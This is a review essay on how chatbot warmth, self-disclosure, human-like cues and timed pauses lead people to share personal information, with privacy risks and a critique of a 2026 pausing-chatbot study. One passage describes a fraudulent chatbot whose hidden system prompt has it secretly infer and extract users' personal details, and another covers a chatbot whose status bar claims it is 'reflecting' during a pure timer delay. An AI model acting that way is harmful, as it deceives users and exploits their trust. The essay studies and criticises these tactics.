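# Chatbots that build trust to elicit personal disclosure: manipulation and privacy risks

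## Self-disclosure to chatbots and why trust matters

A chatbot, or conversational agent, is software that converses with people in text or speech. Most current ones, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from vast amounts of text how to produce a plausible reply. People use chatbots to draft emails and fix code, but also tell them about illnesses, debts, marriages and fears. Psychologists call this self-disclosure, which means telling another party facts, feelings or experiences about oneself.

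How much people disclose depends partly on how the chatbot behaves. Trust-building behaviour is anything a chatbot says or does that makes it seem caring, thoughtful, non-judgemental or discreet, such as a sympathetic phrase or a gentle follow-up question. Perceived empathy, human-like cues and reciprocity (the chatbot answering a disclosure with one of its own) are among the features that make people more willing to share, according to earlier research reviewed in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2026).

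The resulting trust can be affective, based on feeling cared for, or cognitive, based on judging the other party competent and reliable. A patient may have only cognitive trust in a brusque surgeon, while trust in a kind but forgetful friend may be only affective.

A chatbot can encourage disclosure without manipulating the user. A warm tone, for example, can help someone say something they badly need to say. Manipulation influences people by exploiting their weaknesses or false beliefs rather than by giving reasons. A warm tone becomes manipulative when it gets someone to talk by relying on a false belief, such as the belief that nobody else will ever see the conversation.

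### How often people disclose

*Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) provides the best long-run evidence. The researchers recruited 300 ChatGPT users through Prolific, a website that finds paid participants for research. About half lived in the United States and the rest in Germany, Italy, France and Spain. Each person requested their full chat history under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and donated it. The archive holds 138,000 conversations and 825,000 turns (a turn is one user message and its reply) from December 2022 to January 2026. Chats donated afterwards have an advantage over those collected in a laboratory study, because people who do not expect a researcher to read their messages have no reason to tidy them up.

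The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o label each user message for personal data as the GDPR defines it. They checked a sample of 262 turns by hand and found that the model's labels for personal data were right 79% of the time, so the rates below are approximate.

Personal data appeared in 35% of conversations and 22% of turns. Locations, family and friends, and health were the most frequent kinds. When users treated ChatGPT as a companion, more than 35% of turns contained personal data, compared with 18–20% when they treated it as an adviser or assistant. More than half of the conversations about mental health contained personal data, but so did more than half of those about job searches and email drafting. Trust probably has little to do with disclosure in those practical tasks, since people need to describe their work history to get help with a job application, for example.

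Early in the data, 60–70% of participants disclosed something personal. After OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, that share rose steadily to over 90%, and each person disclosed a wider variety of data. Karnam and colleagues read this as a possible sign of deepening trust, but the share would also rise if people sent more messages. It is also unclear from the data whether warmth causes disclosure. Users disclosed in 26% of turns when ChatGPT used human-like language and in 20% when it did not, but a sympathetic reply may be a response to a disclosure rather than its cause. The sample also excludes casual users, since participants needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity.

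A second donation study, Zaman and Garimella's *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), also found frequent disclosure in a different population. It collected histories from 1,057 users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan and found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages. The median user first disclosed personal information within the first 14% of their history. The study used a different labelling model and list of categories from *Bowling with ChatGPT*, so I would not read much into the gap between its rate and the 22% of turns reported there.

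### The path of one message

Suppose a woman in the United States types into ChatGPT, "I've stopped taking my antidepressants and I haven't told my husband." Anyone who has her phone or her password can read that sentence.

When she presses send, the sentence goes to OpenAI's servers. Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), the company also collects her internet address, device type, the time and her approximate location, and it may monitor content for fraud and misuse. OpenAI and its service providers store the text on computers in the US and elsewhere, and OpenAI states on a help page that a limited number of authorised staff can access it. The conversation stays in her history until she deletes it, and OpenAI keeps it longer for some purposes.

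The chatbot may also save information from her sentence in its memory, the store of facts about a user that it carries from one conversation to the next. This information is mainly for the model to use in later chats, but anyone who opens her account settings can also see it. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from ChatGPT users and found that 96% were saved without an explicit request to remember. About half the entries held psychological information, such as one user's fear of failure over career decisions. OpenAI says ChatGPT should not save sensitive details like health unless the user asks, yet of the 65 participants with saved memories, 35% had health information in them.

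Companies also pay human reviewers to judge and improve the model's replies. Cox's *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (2026), which drew on leaked documents and real prompts, reported that these reviewers read ChatGPT conversations, some of them sensitive. Constantin's *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (2026) added that Europe's top court has made the company that collects the data responsible for telling users. According to InternetUA's *Контроль замість анонімності* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Cox's investigation, the reviewers do not see names, and OpenAI tries to remove personal details beforehand but admits that some get through. The woman's sentence contains no name, so a filter that looks for names would leave it unchanged. Google's reviewers also read some Gemini chats. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), the company detaches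 those chats from the user's account and keeps them for up to three years, even if the user deletes the original.

The sentence may then become training data. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) studied 28 policy documents from six large US developers and concluded that all six appear to train on consumers' chats by default, while typically exempting business customers. OpenAI lets users opt out. Its *Europe privacy policy* (2026) cites the company's "legitimate interests", not the user's consent, as the legal ground for training. Training does not require a person to read the message, but models sometimes reproduce passages of their training text, and deleting a chat does not remove what a model has already learned from it.

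Outside parties come last:

- Vendors that host data or provide support and safety services can process the message on OpenAI's instructions.
- Police and other authorities can obtain it. In its policy on government requests, OpenAI (2026) commits to disclosing user data only under valid legal process or in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury.
- A buyer or successor can receive it if the company is sold or goes bankrupt.
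- Advertisers should not see it. OpenAI personalises advertisements for users of its Free and Go plans, but it states that it does not share chat content for advertising. Google states that it does not use Gemini chats to show ads.

Nothing in the chat window changes at any of these steps.

### What a model can infer

From what the woman wrote, a reader could also guess that she has been diagnosed with depression, that she has seen a doctor, and that her marriage is under some strain. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this kind of inference, which produces conclusions the user never stated, from memory, which holds what the user said. In the paper's example, a user asks for help with an email requesting sick leave. From that alone, a model can plausibly guess the user's role at work, her relationship with her manager and something about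 her health.

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) ran the first broad test of how well language models infer personal traits from text. In one example, GPT-4 placed a writer in Melbourne from a comment about waiting for a "hook turn", an unusual manoeuvre that drivers make there. The researchers also labelled 520 Reddit profiles by hand for traits such as age, income and location, and the best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time.

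Wang and colleagues studied the same question in conversations about mental health. One model played a user whose profile came from a US health survey, with instructions to treat personal information as private. Another played a supportive chatbot that could not see the profile. A model then tried to recover 21 attributes of the user from each of the 240 transcripts, whether the user had stated them or only hinted at them. It got about 7 right on the first guess and 8.5 within three guesses. However, the simulated users were more forthcoming about symptoms than real clients, revealing the severity of their depression in 86% of chats, compared with 27% of real counselling sessions. The study therefore probably overstates how much of this clinical information leaks. Real clients, however, revealed their age and sex more often than the simulated users did.

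Models do worse on some traits. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) compared models' guesses with personality questionnaires from 555 interviewees and found clear limitations, although the models they used are now well out of date. Wrong guesses can also do harm. After Zaman and Garimella removed messages in which users described themselves, a model still identified country and gender well above chance, but it misclassified half of the women as men and correctly identified no users aged 45 or over.

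People do not necessarily mind having things inferred about them. Monteiro and colleagues showed 18 regular ChatGPT users 215 inferences drawn from their own histories, and the usual reaction was curiosity. Comfort fell sharply when participants imagined the recipient was an advertiser or an outside app. People seem to care a good deal about who receives their information, but a chat window shows them little about that.

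### The privacy calculus

Why would the woman send the sentence at all? A simple model, the privacy calculus, treats disclosure as a weighing of gains against risk. A person discloses when

b + s > p × L

where b is the practical benefit (useful advice, say), s is the social reward of feeling heard, p is the probability of harm as the person perceives it, and L is the size of the loss if harm comes.

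Suppose b = 2, s = 1, p = 0.3 and L = 15. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from an experiment. The gains are 3 and the expected loss is 4.5, so she keeps silent. Now suppose the chatbot adopts a caring tone that raises s to 2 and lowers her perceived p to 0.2.

| Effect of the tone | b + s | Perceived p × L | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3 | 4.5 | Silence |
| Raises s only | 4 | 4.5 | Silence |
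| Lowers p only | 3 | 3 | Silence (a tie) |
| Both | 4 | 3 | Disclosure |

If her first probability estimate was accurate, the actual expected loss is 4.5 in every row. She now discloses because she expects a net gain of 1, but her actual expected result is a net loss of 0.5.

The rise in s is a real gain, since feeling heard is worth something. The fall in p is suspect, because a kind reply carries no information about how long a company keeps its logs or who reviews them. Affective trust has lowered an estimate that only cognitive trust should change. However, her initial estimate may also have been too high. If the true probability were 0.1, she would have been keeping silent out of excessive fear, and a tone that relaxed her would have helped her.

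The rule poorly describes how people decide what to disclose. People infer risk from cues instead of calculating it, and Wang and colleagues note that some wrongly assume a chatbot conversation is protected like one with a therapist. People also forget what they have already said, so they weigh each message alone while the record grows; the average participant in *Bowling with ChatGPT* had 461 conversations. They also act out of habit. Because a model can infer things they never stated, they cannot know how large L is.

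Trust may not be necessary for disclosure. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, followed 51 daily users in three countries and found that people kept using chatbots they considered unreliable because they felt more capable with them. One said his trust could not be broken because he had never had any. The study concerned errors more than privacy, but it suggests that a large enough benefit can keep people using a chatbot despite their doubts, even if it doesn't have a caring tone.

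### Who gains from the disclosure

"That sounds hard. How long have you felt this way?" could come from a chatbot with any of several purposes behind it.

A health service might deploy a chatbot so that people who cannot afford a therapist, or are ashamed to see one, have somewhere to start. The designers want disclosure because it helps the user, but it also creates a detailed record of the user's worst weeks, which others may later read or lose.

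A company might deploy a chatbot that encourages personal disclosure because it can profit from what users share. Personal conversation can keep subscribers coming back, help target advertisements and supply text for training. King and colleagues argue that the need for training text gives developers an incentive to collect as much as possible from their own customers. In *AI companions are coming. Privacy rules are not ready* (2026), the legal scholar Simon Chesterman goes further, contending that chatbots call themselves "I" because it keeps people sharing. He offers no evidence from inside companies for this claim about motive, but the incentive exists whatever any particular designer intended.

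A fraudster might deploy a chatbot purely to extract data. Staab and colleagues describe how this could work. The operator gives the model two tasks in its system prompt, the instructions it receives before the user's first message. The public task might be helping with travel plans, while the hidden one is finding out personal details. After each message, the model records what it has inferred where the user can't see it, then writes a friendly reply that steers the user towards whatever is still missing.

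## Early experiments: computers that confide first or do not judge

Even without a language model, a program that follows a fixed script can draw out personal details by asking friendly questions, as researchers found decades ago. As early as 1973, people who answered a computer's questions about suicidal thoughts were more honest than people in a conventional assessment, according to the history in *It's Only a Computer* (Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, 2014).

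There are two main explanations for such results. People may treat a talking computer like a person and follow the same manners, or they may relax because no person is there. Each explanation is supported by a classic experiment, and the two have opposite implications for chatbot design.

### A computer that confided first

People tend to respond to a confidence with one of their own. In *Intimate Exchanges*, Moon (2000) tested whether they do the same with a computer. Participants answered personal questions on a machine that displayed only text. Moon varied whether the computer first shared information about itself, and whether its questions moved gradually from harmless topics to intimate ones. In one exchange, the computer said that most users never need its full speed, so much of its potential goes to waste. It then asked about the participant's biggest disappointment in life.

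Participants revealed more intimate information when the computer first shared information about itself, and also when the questions gradually became more intimate. The computer disclosed only plain facts about its hardware, so the effect did not depend on deceiving participants about what it was. In a second experiment, Moon found that an intimate exchange could also change how consumers behaved in later interactions. Moon discussed what the findings meant for marketers in the paper, which appeared in a journal of consumer research.

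The result fits the "computers are social actors" theory, which holds that people apply social rules to any machine that shows social cues, such as language or turn-taking. People rate a computer's performance more favorably when that computer asks for the rating, and they work harder for a computer that has already helped them. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, attributed this politeness and reciprocity to overlearned habits that people follow without thinking. They rejected the idea that people mistake computers for humans. On their account, a user who knows that a chatbot had no childhood may still feel that they should answer its childhood story with one of their own.

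### An interviewer that could not judge

The best-known experiment on judgement took place at the University of Southern California (USC). Participants talked with Ellie, an animated on-screen interviewer that nodded, smiled and said things like "I'm sorry to hear that". The interview began with easy questions, such as where the participant came from, then moved on to symptoms, such as trouble sleeping, and ended with something more cheerful.

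Gratch and colleagues recruited 239 adults through Craigslist and randomly gave each of them one of two explanations of the interviewer. Some heard that artificial intelligence ran it, and others that it was "like a puppet" and that a colleague in another room would see and hear them. Separately, the researchers varied whether a program or a hidden operator really ran it. Everyone met the same sympathetic character, and the researchers could separate the effect of believing that a person was in control from the effect of a person actually being in control.

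Afterwards, participants completed a questionnaire on how much they had feared that the interviewer would think badly of them. The average score was 16.5 for those who believed a computer was running the interview and 18.6 for those who believed an operator was. Impression management, the effort to look good to others, was also lower with the computer (56.3 against 59.8). Gale Lucas led the companion journal article, which also started with 239 recruits, as Hatmaker reported in *Study shows you’re more honest with a virtual doctor*. The article added evidence from behaviour. Participants who believed a computer was running the interview displayed sadness more intensely, and observers rated them as more willing to disclose.

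The effect on fear is probably smaller than the conference paper suggests. The paper reports a difference of 0.75 standard deviations, but its means and standard errors imply about 0.4. The researchers excluded 85 of the 239 participants, some because they did not believe the explanation and others because the operator found out which explanation they had heard. Excluding people after random assignment can leave groups that differ in more than the explanation.

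USC presented the result as a reason for doctors to use virtual humans for screening, but the experiment compared a program with an unseen stranger listening in, not with a doctor. "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there," one participant complained. A patient might react quite differently to a doctor she has known for years.

Some participants believed they were talking to a program while an operator in another room chose its replies. They showed no sign of being more afraid than people who really were talking to a program, which may be the most important result for privacy. Gratch and colleagues quote Weisband and Kiesler's earlier description of this state of mind as "an illusion of privacy". In terms of the privacy calculus, the explanation participants were given lowered the perceived probability of harm but not the actual probability.

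Researchers now use the term "machine heuristic" for the mental shortcut of assuming that machines are more impartial and discreet than humans. According to Samuel Rhys Cox's *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs* (conversational user interfaces), published in 2025, Sundar and Kim found in 2019 that people who held this belief more strongly were also more likely to give a conversational agent personal information. A program may well be impartial, but that does not mean it will keep what people tell it private.

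### Seem human, or seem a machine?

A designer who accepted the social-actors theory would give a chatbot a name, a face and perhaps a backstory, while one who accepted the machine heuristic would leave them out.

| Change to the chatbot | Prediction if people treat computers as social actors | Prediction if people confide in machines because they are machines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It talks about its own feelings | More disclosure | No gain, or less disclosure |
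| Users hear that it is human | As much disclosure, or more | Less disclosure |
| The designer removes its face | Less disclosure | More disclosure |

Both theories could be partly right. Ellie had a face and a sympathetic manner, but participants were still less afraid when they thought it was a program.

Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner (2018) compared the effects of confiding in a chatbot and in a person. Earlier research had left it unclear whether a chatbot would be better, worse or the same, Ho explains in Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health*. Participants chatted online about either their feelings on some concern or plain facts, with a partner they were told was a chatbot or a person. A person wrote the replies in both cases. The 98 participants gained as much emotionally and psychologically from confiding in a supposed chatbot as in a supposed person, and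 most of the psychological benefit came from talking about feelings, according to the summary in *Replika in the Metaverse*.

This favours the social-actors theory, although 98 people in four groups are too few to rule out a modest difference. The study was also more about what people gain from disclosure than how much they disclose. A meta-analysis of 146 studies in which people dealt with either an artificial agent or a human also found that people generally trusted the two about equally. However, they found the artificial agents less likeable and less socially present, and results varied widely between studies.

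### Reciprocity after Moon

Later experiments have only sometimes reproduced Moon's effect. In Joinson's *Knowing me, knowing you*, an early pilot study, some participants in a web survey read personal information about the experimenter before answering six open questions. They wrote more about themselves than the other participants did, but their answers were not significantly more intimate. The extra words might be enough for someone collecting data, since a language model can infer traits from them.

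In 2020, Yi-Chieh Lee and colleagues found that users shared deeper thoughts and feelings over time with a chatbot that talked about itself. *You Go First* randomly assigned 86 people to a chatbot that either did or did not confide in them in return, with a hidden person writing its lines. The preliminary results showed no significant difference, but the experiment looked at whether people formed a friendship with the chatbot, so it did not directly test Moon's finding.

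In *From Small Talk to Rapport* (2026), people worked on a task with a robot that disclosed either a little or a lot, and the results were the opposite of what the researchers had expected from earlier studies. The robot that disclosed a lot described supposed conversations with other people. The researchers suspect that participants did not accept this as genuine sharing, and one participant said it "did not feel like a human conversation". Moon's computer, in contrast, had told people things that a computer could truthfully say about itself.

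The effect of a chatbot's self-disclosure may also depend on how deep it is and what the chatbot looks like. In *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?*, Jang, Lee and Song (2026) had 193 university students complete a short scripted session with an AI counsellor that looked like either a machine or a human. The counsellor disclosed nothing about itself, a little, or deep emotions. With the machine-like counsellor, students felt closest when it disclosed only a little. With the human-like one, their ratings generally rose as the disclosure deepened. The study did not measure how much the students themselves disclosed, so it leaves open whether a counsellor's disclosures lead people to confide in return.

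It could also explain some of the conflicting results. Most earlier experiments compared a chatbot that disclosed with one that didn't. If small disclosures help and large ones backfire, the results would depend on how much each chatbot revealed.

*Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026) concludes from earlier work that a chatbot's disclosure helps when it fits the context and seems appropriate. In Meng and Dai's *Emotional Support from AI Chatbots*, people discussed something stressful with a partner that offered emotional support, disclosed something about itself, did both or did neither. According to Jang and colleagues' account of that experiment, a chatbot that disclosed without offering support was counterproductive for reducing stress.

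Some of the older effects may also be shrinking. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* (2026) repeated an experiment on chatbots with a human-sounding style and reproduced only part of the original result, with generally smaller effects. It mainly measured people's attitude to a brand, so it bears on disclosure only indirectly.

People seem to reciprocate a chatbot's disclosures, but the effect appears fragile. The evidence is strongest for disclosures that are modest, relevant and suited to what the chatbot appears to be. There is much less evidence that people disclose more when a chatbot claims to feel more.

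### Less fear, but not always more disclosure

The finding that people fear a machine's judgement less has held up better than the claim that they therefore tell it more.

In *Digital Confessions* (2024), 286 people talked to a chatbot or a human that showed either high or low empathy. People feared judgement less with the chatbot but trusted the human more, and they reported equally intimate disclosures to both. The lower fear of judgement and the lower trust may have cancelled each other out. Feeling anonymous was the only factor that directly affected how intimate the disclosures were. This is a problem with chatbots that require an account, since a user typing alone in her bedroom may feel anonymous while logged in under her own name.

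*Knowledge cues to human origins facilitate self-disclosure during interactions with chatbots* (Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues, 2025) contradicts the machine heuristic more directly. Participants each had two short conversations with chatbots, but were told that one was a human. They disclosed more to the supposed human and found it more comforting. However, their disclosures to the declared chatbot were more sentimental, and they found it friendlier. The conversations were open-ended, so participants could avoid anything shameful, in which case freedom from judgement would have mattered little to them.

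The subject of the conversation may explain part of the disagreement. Gratch and colleagues note that in older research, computer questionnaires increased honesty most about illegal, unethical or stigmatised behaviour. Samuel Cox's review mentions an experiment by Pickard and Roster in which people were more likely to disclose shame to a voice without a body than to an animated character or a human interviewer. The listener's presence may also affect some people more than others. *Virtual humans elicit socially anxious interactants’ verbal self-disclosure* found that socially anxious people revealed more to a virtual human than to a real person on video.

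A stigmatised subject does not guarantee the effect, though. In *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026) asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation with a doctor in the room, a doctor typing online or a chatbot. Every version ended with the same question, asking whether they ever saw or heard things that others didn't.

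| Questioner | Average willingness to disclose | Average feeling of being uninhibited |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor in the room | 4.78 | 4.76 |
| Doctor online | 4.23 | 4.52 |
| Chatbot | 3.85 | 4.44 |

People were clearly less willing to disclose information to the chatbot than to the doctor in the room. The gap between the chatbot and the online doctor could be due to chance, and so could all the differences in how uninhibited people felt. Alsaad and colleagues conclude that concerns about trust outweigh any relief from judgement when the stakes are high. This conclusion is stronger than their evidence, because nobody disclosed anything and the online comparison partly failed. Many participants in the online doctor group apparently didn't believe they were talking to a doctor. When asked whether they had chatted with a machine, they gave an average of 5.1 out of 7, not far below the 5.9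 in the chatbot group.

Samuel Cox suggests an explanation for these conflicts. People decide what to say by guessing what the listener will think of them, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. A chatbot may seem more capable of judging if it has a human-like face or remembers exactly what the user said last week. In an earlier experiment by Cox, users of a chatbot with no memory between sessions said they did not feel judged, and one compared using it to keeping a journal. The effect of a human-like interviewer may also change with time. Gratch and colleagues cite work in which patients tried harder to look good the longer they dealt with a virtual human, while patients using a text-based system tried less hard over time.

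Cox suggests that a chatbot could show users its "reasoning", including a statement that it will not judge them. He has not tested the idea. It has the same problem as a kind tone, because users cannot learn from either who else can read the conversation.

Designers using language models may no longer have to choose between the two theories. Moon's computer could not follow what people told it, but a current chatbot can respond to the details of an argument or a worry while openly being a machine. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (2026) found the strongest tendency towards deep disclosure among people who saw generative AI as distinctly non-human and felt it followed their way of thinking. The researchers interpret this as the combined effect of feeling understood and not being evaluated. However, the study was exploratory, and people may have confided a great deal first and only then come to feel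 that the AI understood them.

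## A 2026 experiment with a chatbot that pauses before replying

The timing of a reply can make a listener seem caring, regardless of what they say. Counsellors use silence to show attention and to encourage a client to go on, while most chatbots answer as soon as they can. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot that pauses roughly as a counsellor might. They presented their paper, *Hear You in Silence*, at CHI, the main academic conference on how people use computers.

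A six-second pause is an unusually pure case of trust-building behaviour because, unlike a sympathetic sentence, it does not even show that the chatbot has registered what the user wrote.

### From counselling videos to eight strategies

The researchers started with ten YouTube videos of real or simulated counselling sessions, each 20 to 60 minutes long. Three of the researchers independently noted what the client had just said, how long the counsellor stayed silent and what the silence seemed to be for. This gave 289 coded moments. The counsellor answered at once in 84 of them, so 205 involved a silence.

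They grouped the moments into five types of pacing, then split these into eight strategies that a program could carry out.

| Type of pacing | Strategy | What the client is doing | Silence | Times seen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reflective silence | Recognize | Sharing an experience or feeling | 1–2 seconds | 62 |
| Facilitative silence | Reconfirm | Being vague or contradictory | 2–3 seconds | 79 |
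| Facilitative silence | Re-engage | Trailing off | 2–3 seconds | 12 |
| Empathic silence | Reposition | Blaming, or losing hope | 5–6 seconds | 12 |
| Empathic silence | Reconsider | Stating a rigid belief | 2–3 seconds | 17 |
| Empathic silence | Resonate | Reliving a strong emotion | 3–15 seconds | 17 |
| Holding space | Holding | Expressing intense pain | 3–16 seconds | 6 |
| Immediate response | Resolve | Asking a direct question | None | 84 |

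The rarer strategies are based on very little data. Five of the six Holding moments came from one video, and five of the twelve Reposition moments came from another. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that one creator made several of the videos and that other schools of therapy may pace sessions differently.

### How the chatbot handles one message

The chatbot runs on GPT-4o and handles each message in two stages. In the first, the model is prompted to act as a "conversational diagnostician". It reads the latest message and the conversation so far, picks one of the eight strategies and sets a pause in milliseconds. In the second, it follows another prompt to write a reply using the chosen strategy. The program waits out the pause and then shows the reply bit by bit, stopping briefly at each comma and for one to two seconds at each ellipsis.

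Suppose a user types, "I'll never get anywhere. I'm always stuck."

1. The model classifies this as Reposition, because the user seems stuck in a hopeless view of things, and sets a pause of 5.5 to 6 seconds.
2. While the user waits, a status bar reads "Assistant is reflecting quietly".
3. The reply opens with an acknowledgement, such as "I'm just taking that in for a moment...", and the ellipsis adds another second or two.
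4. The reply then offers a gentle question. In the researchers' example, it asks whether the user has thought about any small changes they could try.

The first prompt lists a slightly different sentence, "I'll never be good enough", as an example for Reconsider, a strategy for which the chatbot pauses half as long and asks why the feeling seems so certain. Two researchers later labelled all 426 turns from the experiment by hand, and the chatbot's choice of strategy matched theirs 86% of the time. Agreement was lowest for strategies that depend on subtle emotional cues, such as Resonate (73%).

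A timer adds the extra seconds, which the chatbot does not use to work out a better answer. Jiang and colleagues openly call this a "sort-and-hold" delay, but users see a status bar indicating that the assistant is reflecting.

### Results from 50 people

The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to the pausing chatbot and 25 to an ordinary one that replied without added delay. Both chatbots used GPT-4o. Each participant had two conversations of at least ten minutes, one about a career and one about a relationship.

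Before each conversation, participants read a short story written in the second person. In one, you are burnt out after a year in a job where colleagues shirk and managers criticise you for no clear reason. In the other, your partner has grown distant and keeps scrolling on a phone at dinner. Participants then discussed these concerns with the chatbot and rated it on seven-point scales.

| Measure | Career conversation | Relationship conversation |
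| --- | --- | --- |
| Affective trust | Higher with pauses (5.45 against 4.73) | No clear difference |
| Quality of listening | Higher with pauses (5.74 against 5.05) | No clear difference |
| Cognitive trust | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Human-likeness, smoothness and interactivity | Higher with pauses | Higher with pauses |

In the career conversation, people felt more cared for by the pausing chatbot but did not judge it more competent. That judgement was reasonable, since both groups talked to the same model. Jiang and colleagues suggest that affective trust rose only in this conversation because career problems call for practical advice as well as comfort, so signs of careful thought matter more.

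I am cautious about that explanation. An effect can be statistically significant in one scenario and not the other by chance, especially with 25 people in each group, and the researchers do not report a direct test of whether the two effects differed. They also made twelve comparisons of this kind. The affective-trust result has a p-value of 0.024, so chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 2% of the time. It would not be significant after a strict correction for twelve comparisons.

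The chat logs show a much larger effect on how long people kept talking. According to the reported statistics, if you picked one person at random from each group, the one with the pausing chatbot would have taken more turns about 94% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The equivalent figures are 69% for first-person pronouns such as "I" and "my" and 65% for words associated with emotion. Messages were slightly longer with the pausing chatbot, at 19.9 words against 18.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

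The result for emotion words is also weaker than it appears. The statistics imply that the researchers analysed logs from 47 people, not 50, and that the reported p-value of 0.04 comes from a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the expected direction. With a two-sided test, which they used for the questionnaires, the p-value would be about 0.08. The difference in pronouns would still be statistically significant, at about 0.02.

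### Care or a fault

In interviews, some participants said they had taken the pauses as a sign of effort. One had asked whether it was all right to check a partner's phone. The chatbot paused before advising against it, and the participant found this more convincing than a quick answer, explaining, "If I reply slowly, it also means I am thinking carefully." Others compared the pauses to a sigh, a small breath or a friend's comforting pat.

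The pauses bothered other participants. One was irritated and wondered whether the system was malfunctioning. Another assumed the status bar was an excuse for slow loading, and a third forgot what they had been about to say. Several expected a machine to be fast, so the pauses made the chatbot seem less capable. The machine heuristic, which can make people more willing to confide in a computer, lowered these users' opinion of the chatbot.

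The story about the phone shows how a pause could help someone manipulate a user. The advice was probably sound, but the delay would have made bad advice more convincing too.

### Did the pauses cause the difference?

The pausing chatbot differed from the ordinary one in several ways besides its pauses, most importantly in its prompt. The ordinary chatbot was told little more than to be an expert assistant and "facilitate a supportive and reflective conversation", while the pausing one had detailed instructions for each strategy. Its whole reply might be "A bit tiring sometimes?" for Reconfirm or "And because..." for Re-engage. Replies like these prompt the user to say more, which could explain the extra turns even if the pauses had no effect.

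The pausing chatbot also had its own status labels, whereas the ordinary one showed only "Thinking..." and "Answering...". If a user typed nothing for 60 seconds, the pausing chatbot sent a message such as "I'm still here if you want to continue." When a user was in great distress, it led them through a breathing exercise.

In about four out of five turns, the chosen strategy called for an initial wait of three seconds or less. Waits that short are unlikely to have produced such a large difference in turns by themselves.

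Jiang and colleagues checked whether the two chatbots were saying different things. They used a language model to turn each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar the replies were within and between the groups. They found no significant difference. However, this method is better at detecting a change of subject than a change of manner. For example, a question about burnout and a list of tips about burnout could score as quite similar.

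The researchers measured disclosure by counting the total number of emotion words and pronouns each person used, and those totals rise with every extra turn. They do not report counts per message or per hundred words. Since the groups differed far more clearly in turns than in emotion words, the typical message may have been no more emotional with the pausing chatbot.

It is also unclear how much of this was personal disclosure. Participants were responding to a story they had just read, so "I feel stuck at work" might have been about their own lives or about the story. Even the question about checking a partner's phone could have come from the story, in which the partner is always looking at a phone. The interface also offered ready-made questions that participants could click to add to their message. One of these, "Why do I feel so unmotivated even though I liked this job at first?", contains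 two first-person pronouns but reveals nothing about the person who clicked it.

Nobody counted disclosures of sensitive data, such as diagnoses, names, employers or debts, so the experiment can't show that pauses lead people to reveal information that a company or a fraudster might want. A user can write at length about sadness without revealing their identity, and can disclose a diagnosis in a few words.

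The questionnaire may also have nudged people towards the expected answer. One of the three items on affective trust reads, "The chatbot's response pace makes me feel it was responding to me caringly." Three of the six items on listening also mention pace or speed. None of the items on cognitive trust do, and cognitive trust did not change. The wording can't explain every result, because ratings of human-likeness also rose even though those items didn't mention pace.

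A cleaner experiment would give both groups the same active-listening prompts and labels, and add the pauses for only one group. It would also need a more varied sample. All 50 participants were aged 18 to 34 and came from an East Asian cultural background. The researchers note that silence can signify respect or thoughtfulness in that cultural context, and warn that the same pause might come across as indifference elsewhere.

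### What a delay does by itself

Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) came closer to isolating the effect of the delay in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*. They had 240 people in the United States use GPT-4o for tasks such as writing a slogan or advising a distracted coworker. The first word of each reply appeared after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, depending on the group. The prompts did not change with the delay, and participants saw no label indicating that the model was thinking.

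| Delay | Thoughtfulness (out of 7) | Share who noticed a delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 seconds | 5.76 | 27% |
| 9 seconds | 6.09 | 66% |
| 20 seconds | 6.11 | 82% |

People rated the answers as more thoughtful after a longer wait, although the same model wrote them all. Of the 140 who noticed a delay, about 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing, 45% said it made little or no difference, and 14% suspected a technical problem.

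The delay did not affect how many prompts people sent or how much they trusted the information. This makes it more likely that the extra turns in *Hear You in Silence* came from the prompts, though people may behave differently when they are upset than when they are writing slogans. Trust in information is close to cognitive trust, and neither experiment found that waiting changed this kind of trust. Tan and colleagues did not ask whether people felt cared for.

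Older experiments give conflicting results on whether slowness makes people trust a machine. In *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020) reported seven studies with 1,928 people in total. In one, participants imagined they were admissions officers predicting how well students would do, with help from either a colleague or an algorithm. They judged slow predictions to be more accurate than fast ones when they came from a colleague, but less accurate when they came from an algorithm.

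People took slowness as a sign of effort in both cases. According to Efendić and colleagues, they give algorithms no credit for that effort because they think prediction is easy for algorithms and hard for humans. If so, a slow machine might gain trust at a task that people consider hard for machines. Comforting someone could be such a task, which would fit the results from the pausing chatbot. But the pauses had no clear effect on trust when the topic was a troubled relationship, which seems at least as hard for a machine as a troubled career.

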